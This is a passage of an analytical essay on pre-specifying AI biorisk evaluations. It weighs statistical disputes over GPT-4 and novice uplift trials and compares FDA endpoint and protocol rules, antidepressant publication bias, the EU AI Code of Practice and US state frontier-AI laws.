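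Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI shouldn't have used the correction. It is meant for researchers who search through many possible relationships without a clear hypothesis, but the main question in this study was obviously whether GPT-4 made people more accurate. Marcus suspected an honest mistake, but said its effect was the reverse of p-hacking, because an unnecessary correction made a worrying result look insignificant.

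Marcus is right about the main question, but the correction also makes real effects harder to detect, which is easy to overlook in a safety test. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual threshold, correcting for ten tests reduces that chance to about 50%. Drug regulators accept this reduction because they worry about approving a useless drug. In a test of whether AI helps people make biological weapons, missing a real effect is probably worse than reporting a false one.

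Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. The experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which Marcus compares to five coins all landing the same way, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 people did every task, so if the GPT-4 group had better biologists, it would tend to lead on all five. Marcus also points to one task on which 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score, compared with 1 of 25 without it. That difference has a P of about 0.17, and Marcus picked it from ten such comparisons, which calls for a correction for multiple comparisons.

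The scoring was also disputed, because a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones in that part of the task. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected that someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. Active Site's main outcome has a similar drawback. Strict scoring is realistic, because a single failed step can ruin the process, but it makes partial help from AI much harder to detect.

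A registration that named total accuracy as the main outcome would have prevented the argument over the correction. OpenAI would have had to report a significant increase in accuracy, though it could still have argued that the increase was too small to be dangerous. Marcus called for a larger study of experts with a single preregistered test and no correction. Active Site later ran a study with a single preregistered test, but its participants were novices.

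In the 2024 study, the experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, while the students used one that could refuse. The study therefore doesn't establish that experts gain more from AI than beginners do.

### Weighing the trial

The main comparison in the Active Site trial can be taken nearly at face value, because the team assigned people at random, graded their work blind and reported the outcome it had registered. The only change that could matter is the lower threshold for virus production, which the team adopted without knowing which group it would help.

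Nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. If AI had tripled the odds of success, we would expect most of the nine to be in the AI group, and a split of four to five would be about one-sixth as probable as if AI had made no difference. The table gives the same calculation for smaller effects and repeats it for the four separate tasks after pipetting.

| If AI multiplied the odds of success by | Evidence from the main outcome | Evidence from the four tasks |
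| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 1.5 to 1 for no effect | 4 to 1 for this effect |
| 2 | 2.4 to 1 for no effect | About even |
| 3 | 6 to 1 for no effect | Over 90 to 1 for no effect |

The last column is calculated as if the tasks were independent and AI helped equally with all of them, so it overstates the evidence in both directions. It is an alternative to the middle column and shouldn't be added to it, because three of the four tasks make up the main outcome.

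Suppose a reader initially considers no effect and the three effects in the table equally likely, at 25% each. The main outcome alone would reduce the chance of a tripling to about 7%. Using the four tasks instead, at half weight because they overlap, would reduce it to about 2%. The chance that AI helped at all would barely change, from 75% to 77%. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large benefit but almost no evidence against a small one. The main result is accurately described as "no significant difference", but it does not show that AI had no benefit.

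The registration contributed less to this than one might expect. If the team had been free to headline whichever of the five outcomes in the results table looked worst for AI, a report that the AI group had done no better would have favoured no effect over a doubling of the odds by about 2.8 to 1. With the main outcome fixed in advance, the same report favours no effect by about 3.4 to 1. The difference is small partly because Hong and colleagues published all five outcomes, so readers can check that most of the others leaned towards AI.

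The registration would have mattered more if someone had wanted to claim that AI helps novices. The cell culture result among regular attenders had a P of 0.025 and could have been presented as a credible main finding on its own. A team free to choose among four independent tasks would find at least one significant result about 19% of the time even if AI had no effect, compared with 5% for a single registered test. Allowing a choice between all participants and regular attenders would raise that chance further.

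It's harder to decide how far the result applies outside the trial. The team made the work easier for both groups by simplifying some tasks and supplying equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain. But the participants weren't especially skilled at using AI. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, which suggests that beginners leave much of a model's ability unused. However, people who used AI more in Active Site's trial weren't clearly more successful at cell culture, so more practice might not have helped much.

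The trial's main weakness as evidence today is that it tested models from mid-2025, and developers have released much more capable ones since. A developer releasing a model in December 2026 can use the trial's figure of 6.6% as a rough estimate of the share of novices who succeed without AI, but needs new evidence to show that its own model wouldn't raise that share.

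## How regulators treat evidence specified in advance

The result of the Active Site trial had no automatic consequences. When a drug company runs a trial to win approval, however, the result on the outcome it named beforehand largely determines whether it can sell the drug. Drug regulation therefore shows the effect advance specification can have when it has legal force.

### Primary and secondary endpoints

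The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts a trial's outcomes, which it calls "endpoints", into three groups in its guidance for companies, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022). Primary endpoints determine whether the trial has shown that the drug works. Secondary endpoints can add to that finding, for instance by showing that a heart drug that keeps people out of hospital also helps them live longer. All other endpoints are exploratory and generally can't support a conclusion.

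A good result on a secondary endpoint counts only if the drug has already succeeded on its primary endpoints. In a podcast about the guidance, the FDA says that a drug that shows no effect on its primary endpoints won't get approved. Without this rule, a company could search for a lucky result. With ten independent endpoints, the chance that a useless drug seems to help on at least one rises from the usual 2.5% to about 22%. A company that misses its primary endpoint and succeeds on another may have found a real benefit, but the usual way to prove it is to run another trial with that benefit as the primary endpoint.

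The primary endpoint isn't always the most important one. In some cancer trials, companies use the time until the disease gets worse as the primary endpoint and survival as a secondary one, because an effect on the disease shows up sooner and is easier to detect. Only nine people achieved Active Site's main outcome, which made an effect hard to detect, the problem this practice is meant to avoid.

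For some diseases, the FDA wants success on two endpoints. A migraine drug may have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. This protects patients from drugs that treat only part of the disease, but it also makes good drugs harder to approve. If a trial has an 80% chance of success on each of two independent endpoints, it has only a 64% chance of success on both. Some people have suggested loosening the significance threshold for each endpoint to compensate, but the FDA says this is not acceptable and prefers larger trials.

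### Agreeing a trial's design beforehand

A company can ask the FDA to approve the design of a trial, but only before the trial starts. The FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018) describes the procedure. The company normally meets the FDA first, then submits a complete protocol with its planned statistical analysis, and the FDA aims to reply within 45 days.

An agreement covers the most important parts of the design, such as who can take part, doses, endpoints and the main analyses. Once the trial has begun, the FDA can change its position only if the company consents in writing or a substantial scientific issue has come up, such as new evidence that the agreed endpoint doesn't matter much to patients. If the company switches endpoints without permission, the FDA is no longer bound. The agreement doesn't guarantee approval, since the trial may fail or the application may have other problems.

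Companies don't need a special protocol assessment agreement to run a trial, but the FDA's drug centre issued more than 1,000 between 1997 and 2016. Many companies evidently think the certainty is worth the trouble. The centre rescinded fewer than 1% of the agreements, but the FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* argues that every rescission makes them less valuable, especially when a trial is nearly finished.

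Review by a regulator is much stronger than an ordinary registration, because the regulator can reject the evidence and reads the plan while the company can still change it.

### What the FDA knew about antidepressants

The FDA also knows which trials exist, because companies have to register with it every trial they intend to use in an application, along with the exact methods. They later submit the results obtained with those methods and the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyse. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared these records with the published literature on 12 antidepressants that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2004.

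| The FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's judgement | Unpublished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51%. The journals contained 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) seemed positive. The average effect of the drugs was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the journals made the drugs look about a third more effective than they were.

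The "questionable" trials show how much the primary endpoint matters. This group included trials that missed their primary endpoint but did well on several secondary ones. The FDA didn't count them as successes, but journals published half of the group as positive. In all 11 articles that conflicted with the FDA, the registered primary result was not significant, and nine of the articles left it out.

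Turner and colleagues judged for themselves whether an article gave a positive impression. Of the 48 articles that seemed positive, 37 (77%) matched the FDA's conclusion and 11 did not, though another team might have counted slightly more or fewer than 11. A doctor who trusted a particular article would therefore usually have been right. Unpublished trials were a bigger problem, because a doctor who assumed that there were few other trials would have been wrong.

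The FDA approved all 12 drugs despite knowing about the failed trials. A trial can miss a real effect, and depression trials evidently do so often. Knowing about every trial still let the FDA see how well the drugs worked.

### Newer antidepressants

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the drugs' 30 trials positive, almost the same share as for the older drugs, and companies published all 15. Of the other 15, 7 (47%) were published in agreement with the FDA's judgement, up from 11%. The published results overstated the average effect by 0.05, down from 0.10.

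For vilazodone, one of the four drugs, a regulator can weigh the same results differently from a journal reader. Journals published both of its positive trials but none of its five negative ones. If the drug did nothing, the chance of success in two trials out of two would be 1 in 1,600, while the chance of success in at least two out of seven would be about 1 in 80. Two successes in seven trials are still good evidence that the drug works, but the chance of getting them by luck is about 20 times what a journal reader would think.

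The FDA could also see why some of the trials might have failed. Both successful trials used 40 milligrams, while three of the five failed ones used no more than 20. When Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the gap between the journals and the FDA almost disappeared for the four drugs combined. That comparison is somewhat biased in the drugs' favor, because the FDA approves doses based partly on which ones succeeded.

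Public registration may have helped to get the failures published. Turner and colleagues list 15 non-positive trials. Eight have a public registry number, and six of those eight were published in line with the FDA's judgement. Only one of the seven without a number was, and the other six were the only ones of the 15 that were never published. But five of the seven were vilazodone trials, so the history of one drug could explain much of the difference. Turner and colleagues think registration rules and other policy changes probably played a major part in the improvement, but they accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of it anyway.

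### The EU's code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is closer to drug regulation than any other current rules on AI. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter must write a framework with measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. The framework must explain how the company will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation. The company can't go ahead with a model until the risk is acceptable.

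The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to set their criteria for acceptable risk in advance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this critical because it stops companies from adjusting how much risk they tolerate just before a release, although they choose the level themselves. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* similarly calls the code's risk tiers a form of pre-commitment.

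A company has to confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and by then it may have finished many of its tests. The EU's AI Office, which oversees these models, receives the framework within five business days of its confirmation. The company can update the framework later if it records what it changed, when and why. A risk tier such as "Can help a novice make a known pathogen" can also leave the company to decide which tests and scores would show that a model has reached it.

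Under the code, the company also has to give the AI Office every result relevant to understanding the model's risks, along with the methods, scoring and elicitation. It has to describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. Developers following the STREAM standard are similarly expected to say what would have changed their conclusion.

The office also gets at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. That is far less than the raw data the FDA receives. If a faulty tool had spoiled a tenth of the runs, five random samples would include a spoiled run only about 41% of the time. The office can ask for more samples, but it may see no reason to if the first five look fine.

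### American laws and international guidance

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois law, SB 315, largely follows them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law firm lists the main duties as publishing a safety framework, issuing transparency reports, reporting serious incidents and registering with the state.

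None of those duties involves filing a plan for a particular evaluation. Several developers have published frameworks that contain capability thresholds, and so have stated some of their acceptance criteria in advance. But these thresholds, like the EU's tiers, leave open the choice of tests and scores.

Illinois also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have an annual audit by an independent third party, which neither of the other two laws requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits begin in January 2028, the same date that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives for the duty to have a framework. The auditor examines the developer's compliance (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), which is different from retesting the model.

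The audit could encourage developers to write vaguer frameworks, because a vague promise is hard to break. It could also make registration more credible if a developer promised in its framework to register every evaluation and the auditor checked that it had.

The US government also has a voluntary testing framework, but Semafor reported that the White House doesn't plan to publish the details. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials agree on tests or pass marks with a developer before seeing its model.

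Official guidance for evaluators mostly covers what to report after testing. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* is part of a series from the international network of government AI institutes. It recommends that evaluators explain the purpose of a test and report the methods, the model's settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. It does not recommend that they record any of this before testing. The closest the network has come to that is agreeing, as UK AISI reported, that evaluators should know what they are testing for before they start.

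| Rule or guidance | Fixed in advance | Reported later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice | Measurable risk tiers and acceptance criteria, at least two weeks before release | All relevant results, methods and random samples, to the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | A published safety framework | Transparency reports and serious incidents |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A published safety framework | The same, plus an annual audit of compliance from 2028 |
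| US voluntary testing framework | Not public | Not public |
| Guidance from the international network | The purpose of the test | Methods, settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest |

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

A drug company has to show that its drug has an effect, whereas an AI developer usually hopes its evaluation won't find one. A small or careless study can therefore keep a drug from being approved, but it makes an AI developer more likely to get an all-clear. The FDA warns companies that failing to show an effect doesn't prove there is none, yet an all-clear depends on that inference. A regulator that copied the FDA's rules on significance would be guarding against false alarms rather than false all-clears, which are the main danger.

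Regulators can partly fix this by making the developer prove that the capability is absent. Suppose the developer has to show that the whole 95% interval for a model's score is below 30%. A model that gets 10 of 50 questions right has an interval of about 11% to 33% and fails. A model that gets 40 of 200 right also scores 20%, but its interval is about 15% to 26%, so it passes. A small test now hurts the developer, as a small trial hurts a drug company. Weak elicitation still helps the developer because it lowers the whole interval, so the regulator would have to judge the elicitation plan separately.

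Drug trials also have better endpoints than AI evaluations. Most people agree that strokes and deaths matter, and researchers can count them in patients. Sometimes the FDA accepts a substitute, such as a blood test result that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and later trials can check whether it does. AI evaluators nearly always have to rely on substitutes when they test for catastrophic misuse, and nobody can check those against real attacks.

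*Declare and Justify* proposes a rule that would put the burden of proof on the developer, as drug law does. A developer that couldn't justify the assumptions behind its tests would have to stop developing the model. But the paper also argues that nobody currently knows how to justify some of those assumptions, so applying the rule strictly would halt frontier model development. A regulator that didn't intend this would need a lower standard of proof.

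Models also change much faster than drugs. Patients take the same pill that was tested in the trial, while a developer may change a model several times during the 45 days the FDA takes to read a protocol. The FDA has a milder version of this problem with drugs that depend on a diagnostic device. It may cancel its agreement if a company alters the device during the trial in a way that makes the results harder to interpret. Under the EU code, a company that materially changes a model has to assess it again before releasing the change. It also has to update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

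AI regulators also have less power than the FDA. Drug companies send their plans to the FDA because they can't sell the drug otherwise, so the antidepressant studies could treat the FDA's records as nearly complete. The separate American law on public trial reporting relies on fines, and by early 2022 more than $5 billion in fines had built up uncollected, according to Turner and colleagues. A fine for not filing a plan wouldn't have the same effect as the FDA's power to block sales unless someone enforced it.

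### What AI regulators could borrow

Something like the special protocol assessment could work for AI if the regulator approved a test instead of a model. A developer and a government institute could agree on the tasks, the amount of elicitation and the pass mark months before the final model existed, so a 45-day review would cause no delay. They could then use the same agreement for each new version. The FDA excludes trials that have already begun. The equivalent rule for AI would exclude tests that the developer has already run on the model, and it would be easiest to enforce if the institute kept the questions.

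The institute would have to cancel these agreements far more often than the FDA does, because people constantly find better ways to prompt models, and each one would count as a substantial scientific issue. It may be simpler to let every agreement expire after six months, so that developers don't see a cancellation as a broken promise.

Regulators could also borrow the rule that a product must succeed on every essential endpoint. If a developer had to pass all ten of its agreed tests, it would gain nothing by publicizing only its best result. But this rule would produce more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags a harmless model 5% of the time and the tests are independent, about 40% of harmless models would fail at least one. Developers would then ask for easier pass marks, as some people have asked the FDA for looser thresholds. A follow-up test agreed in advance would be better, since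 it could clear a harmless model without making it easier for a dangerous one to pass the first round. The follow-up would have to be more sensitive than the original test, or it would give the developer a second chance to pass by luck.

A complete list of trials like the FDA's would be harder to compile for AI, because a developer can test a model without telling anyone. But a regulator could at least require developers to submit every plan and result from their formal tests, including tests they abandoned. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams want policymakers to demand higher standards of AI research, and suggest that conferences and journals make preregistration compulsory. That could improve the academic literature, but developers can publish system cards without a journal's permission, so a requirement for them would have to come from a government or a large customer.

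The plans wouldn't all have to be public. The Canadian guidance already distinguishes between what evaluators should make public and what they should share only with trusted bodies such as governments. The EU's AI Office is well placed to start collecting plans, since it already receives companies' frameworks and evaluation results. If it also held a dated plan for each major evaluation, it could check the results against the plan, as the FDA does.
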